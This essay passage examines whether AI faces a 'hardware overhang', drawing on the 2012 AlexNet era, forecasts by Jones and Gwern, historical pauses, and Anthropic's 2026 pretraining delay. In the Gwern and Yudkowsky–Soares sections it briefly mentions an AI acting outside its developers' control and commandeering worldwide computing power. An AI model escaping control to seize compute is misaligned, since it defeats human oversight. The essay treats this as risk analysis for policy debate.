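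Whether there was an overhang depends most on what a strong team in 2012 could have done with the methods of the day and a very large budget. Hernandez and Brown first considered defining algorithmic progress this way, but gave up because nobody can observe the outcome. They suggested approximating it by having talented physicists and mathematicians who had never learned modern methods work on the problem without access to recent results, but thought this would cost too much. Training AlexNet's design with 500 times its original compute would be far cheaper, since it would take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a two-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. It would show what the old methods could do at that scale, but not what the team would have invented with that much compute.

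## What the episode shows about later jumps and about pausing AI

Nobody has published that experiment, so the size of the 2012 gap remains an estimate. People have nonetheless used the idea of an overhang, and sometimes the example of the 2010s, to predict sudden jumps in AI and to argue against pausing its development. Both arguments depend on the assumption that a field can quickly turn spare hardware into much better systems.

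### A forecast from 2020

Andy Jones made such a prediction in July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. He used "overhang" to mean that people have long been able to build transformative AI but have not realised it, so the first such system is far more capable than anyone expected. He put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so spending $1 billion on a model 100 times larger seemed entirely plausible to him. Waymo, a driverless-car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

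Jones also thought compute could be much cheaper than it was for GPT-3. His $5 million figure assumed data centre chips that cost $10,000 each and perform 30 trillion FLOP per second. Spread over a year, that price works out to about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. On a $1,000 gaming card rated at 125 trillion low-precision operations per second, a petaflop/s-day would cost about $25. He suspected other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching that price, since otherwise GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner. He concluded that existing technology budgets could support models 100 to 1,000 times larger, and that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger on a timescale of months.

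Nine months later, nobody had announced a training run close to 100 times the size of GPT-3's. Jones called his post "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He had assumed GPT-3 changed other people's minds about as much as his, although he knew of no one else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but convincing the people who controlled the money had proved much harder than he expected.

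He was roughly right about the budgets but wrong about how quickly they would grow. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 65 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, and Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. He already had reason to expect slower growth from the 2010s. Even at OpenAI's rate of one doubling every 3.4 months, the fastest on record, a 100-fold rise takes nearly two years, and his forecast required it sooner. In both periods the money was available years before anyone spent it, because engineers had to learn to use larger clusters and executives had to believe that larger models would be worth the cost.

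Gwern Branwen blamed the delay after GPT-3 on the same disbelief that had held back neural networks before AlexNet. In 2021 he wrote that no one at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling or wanted to commit the money. He argued that GPT-3 had used up one overhang, the amount a company would spend on a small industrial research project, but that others remained. A much larger model would cost something like a tenth of what a drug company loses on a failed drug. By his estimate, the cost of hardware would keep halving every year or two. Developers could also compress trained models to run on far less hardware, and an AI acting outside its developers' control might use computers all over the world.

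A company closes the budget gap by deciding to spend more, as companies did in the 2010s. The gap due to cheaper chips grows as long as nobody trains a larger model, so this is the gap a pause would widen.

### Other technologies after a pause

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched the histories of other technologies for overhangs that had followed a pause. He looked for cases in which progress followed a clear trend, stopped for an outside reason such as a war or a law, and then caught up quickly because an important input had improved in the meantime. He examined several hundred graphs, mostly from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries on production and cost. He found no good example there or among technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed.

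The closest example was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War shifted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get the engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years. But they did not quite reach the old trend line, and progress soon stopped again. Heninger noted that the record had little economic or military value, so few people spent much money on it. If it had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine earlier and the record might have risen more smoothly.

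He also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved considerably during the ban, so alcohol might have become suddenly cheaper when it ended. He could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a large fall in price.

Optical cables followed exactly the pattern he was looking for, with a trend, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. He excluded them because the technology itself caused the pause. Most new generations of cable needed one significant design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. He excluded particle accelerators for the same reason. He wrote that AI might also stall for technical reasons and then grow rapidly under a new approach, but that this was a different concern from an overhang caused by policy.

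The 2010s fall under that exclusion, because no law or war kept researchers from training neural networks on graphics cards before 2012. Missing data, missing techniques and disbelief held them back. Like the fourth generation of optical cable, AlexNet needed several advances together, in its case graphics cards, ImageNet and new training methods. Heninger's negative answer is therefore not evidence against an overhang in 2012, but the 2010s also do not provide the example he failed to find.

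One reader told Heninger that comparisons with jet engines were unnecessary, because the history of deep learning already showed researchers beating the best results soon after hardware improved. The Lugano group's records fit this description, but none of them followed a pause, so they show only that better hardware helps, which nobody disputes. Another reader suggested the naval treaties that limited battleships between the world wars, after which the United States built a far larger fleet. Heninger found the tonnage records unreliable. He also thought the size of a navy depends mainly on the international situation, and by then a war had started.

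A reader of the AI Impacts survey raised a more serious objection, that most technologies may lack overhangs because their bottleneck is research into the technology itself. If AI's bottleneck is compute, then compute will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI development pauses. Training compute has mattered more to AI than engines did to most of the technologies in the survey, so the lack of historical examples of overhangs is only moderate evidence against one in AI.

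Heninger offered three explanations for the absence. First, governments rarely lift a ban completely on the planned date, because the coalition that won it still exists and the industry that opposed it has grown weaker. When American scientists suspended experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, strict guidelines replaced the suspension the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. Second, a ban drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people. Third, the banned technology may be a major source of demand for the input that is supposed to keep improving, so the ban could slow that improvement.

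### New chess programs on old computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke measured a different kind of gap by estimating how well a recent chess program would play on old computers. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By hippke's estimate, the program Stockfish 8 would play at the same level on a 486, a type of home computer on sale in 1994.

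The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, rates Stockfish 8 at about 3,400 on the Elo scale used in chess under modern tournament conditions, and still about 3,000 with the compute of a 1997 home computer. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points out of eleven. hippke put the hardware overhang in chess at about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute. Another reader used hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish with Fritz, the winner of the 1995 world computer championship, and estimated that Stockfish could have won with about a fiftieth of the compute.

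The tests gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory, which, as hippke acknowledged in the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang*, would have worked on a 486 but was almost unheard of at the time. Chess programs based on neural networks also lost more of their strength on slow hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* outlines an experiment to test whether newer programs are better mainly because their designers wrote them for larger machines. The experiment would compare an old and a new program on both 1995 and recent hardware. Gundlach and colleagues made much the same comparison between LSTMs and transformers.

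Deep learning has a result similar to the one in chess. The best network of 2019 reached AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the compute. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards for five and a half days, or 11 card-days. By this measure the hardware of 2012 was far more than sufficient, since one of those cards could in principle have trained the 2019 network to the same accuracy in about six hours.

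But nobody in 1994 could have written Stockfish 8, and nobody in 2012 knew how to design the network of 2019, so Stein-Perlman's objection to measuring an overhang against the best possible methods applies here too. The chess result also doesn't imply a jump, because programmers developed the better methods over about two decades, while computers were improving. A similar gap would produce a sudden rise in capability only if researchers found many of the better methods at once.

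### The case against a pause

The overhang objection to a pause is that chips would improve or pile up during the pause, so capabilities would leap once it ended. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each new level of AI than with steady progress, and society would have less time to adjust. If this is right, a pause could leave the world less safe even though it delays dangerous AI.

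Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument in 2023 for building advanced AI sooner. He said there would then be less of a compute overhang, so progress afterwards should be more gradual. Readers disagreed about which overhang he meant. One interpretation was that after a ten-year delay, a system that would now need a huge amount of compute might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

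Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone, reply in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that gradual growth in compute need not produce changes slow enough for people to adapt to. Intelligence evolved gradually from chimpanzee level to human level, but other animals still had no time to adapt. An AI that used much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand smarter-than-human AIs to run at thousands of times human speed. They think there is a lot of room for such gains, because a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a human being uses about as much as a large light bulb.

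They add that a large training run would still leave enough hardware free to run many copies of the model. Scaling up quickly may even increase this surplus. Under the rule of training on 20 tokens per weight, a cluster 100 times faster can train a model with ten times as many weights in the same time. It can then run ten times as many copies, because the compute needed to produce each token grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

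Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that exposing people to ever smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach anyone how to make AI safe, since nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want. They call Altman's argument hollow because he then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His conduct is weak evidence about the argument, because a data centre that is always busy training the largest possible models leaves no spare hardware for a sudden increase in training compute. It does add to the hardware that could run copies of a model. By August 2026 Altman was saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*.

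### What the 2010s can support

The history of the 2010s partly supports the claim that available compute can far exceed what researchers use, since a strong team in 2012 could probably have trained a network with about 500 times AlexNet's compute. But no rule caused the delay, so lifting one would not have ended it.

The history fits less well with the claim that a field uses its spare hardware at once. Record training compute took five years to rise 300,000-fold, and most of the rise came from higher spending. This is only partly reassuring, because developers after a pause, unlike those in 2012, would have scaling laws to predict the return on a larger run and software to divide it among many thousands of chips. They would also know roughly when the pause was due to end, and could prepare.

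The 2010s are a poor guide to whether chips would keep improving during a pause on AI. Gamers were paying for better graphics cards, so the cards would have improved even if nobody had trained a neural network on them. Land speed records also relied on a component developed for a much larger market, since racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines. AI is now one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, as Heninger pointed out, so a pause would probably slow chip progress. The effect would be smaller if the pause covered only training, since companies would still need chips to run existing models.

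Buying chips has also become slower. In 2012 a student could order the best card for training neural networks from a shop. OpenAI now probably has more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Epoch AI's best guess is that each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a cluster and using it. It expects a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, five years later than current growth implies. A laboratory that came out of a pause with plenty of money would still have to wait for buildings, power and chips.

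A rough calculation shows how much compute might accumulate during a pause. The performance per dollar of AI chips has been rising by about 49 per cent a year. A laboratory that spends the same on its first training run after a pause as on its last run before it gains only that improvement. If it instead keeps adding chips during the pause at OpenAI's recent rate, and uses the same share of them for training, its next run can be larger. The last column gives the growth in training compute if the present trend had continued without a pause.

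| Length of pause | Same budget, cheaper chips | Stock of chips keeps growing | No pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.05× | 1.09× | 1.2× |
| One year | 1.5× | 2.2× | 5× |
| Two years | 2.2× | 4.8× | 25× |
| Five years | 7× | 52× | 3,100× |

Cheaper chips alone would recover about a quarter of the lost growth, measured in doublings, and a growing stock of chips about half. After a five-year ban, the jump would equal between one and two and a half years of normal progress in compute. That is enough to matter, but AI would still be well behind where it would have been without the ban. The jump would be smaller if the ban reduced demand for chips, and larger if companies could raise their budgets sharply afterwards. Raising budgets sharply is harder now than in 2012, when a training run cost about as much as a good home computer.

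Better algorithms could add more to the jump after a pause than the chips do. At the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, five years of uninterrupted research would cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 243. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on whether the pause covers research as well as large training runs. Researchers confined to small experiments would probably find less, because most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. But they could still invent such methods during the pause, and the advantage would appear when large runs resumed.

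The gain in capability from a given amount of extra compute is also uncertain. Estimates suggest that a 500-fold increase in compute with AlexNet's methods would cut ImageNet errors by a third to a half. That is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the jump in the pause argument. Today's systems might gain more from extra compute, because they can help with AI research. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the difference to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report. Chips that accumulated during a pause could run many more such assistants when it ended. In the 2010s, companies could not use extra GPUs to run AI research assistants.

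### Anthropic's delay in 2026

A small voluntary delay is under way at Anthropic. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 count of training compute, announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says the purpose was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

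Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely. None of these depends on hardware accumulating. The first is an objection to stopping while others continue. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wanted Amodei to say whether a pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable. An overhang would be a problem even in such a pause, because chips can accumulate in every country at once.

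The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the group's response to Amodei's essay, calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Most of the six weeks may never have been lost, because one company's pretraining is a small part of the work and smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues. The short postponement therefore need not reflect the rapid catch-up described in the overhang argument. By the figures in the table, hardware would contribute only 5 to 9 per cent more compute.

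Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI could become superhuman. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They attribute the modest effect to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Again, continuing research limits the delay, not a stockpile of chips.

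Hardware would matter more in the slowdown that Lifland favours. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A considerable surplus of chips could build up during a slowdown that long unless the agreement also limited their production or use.
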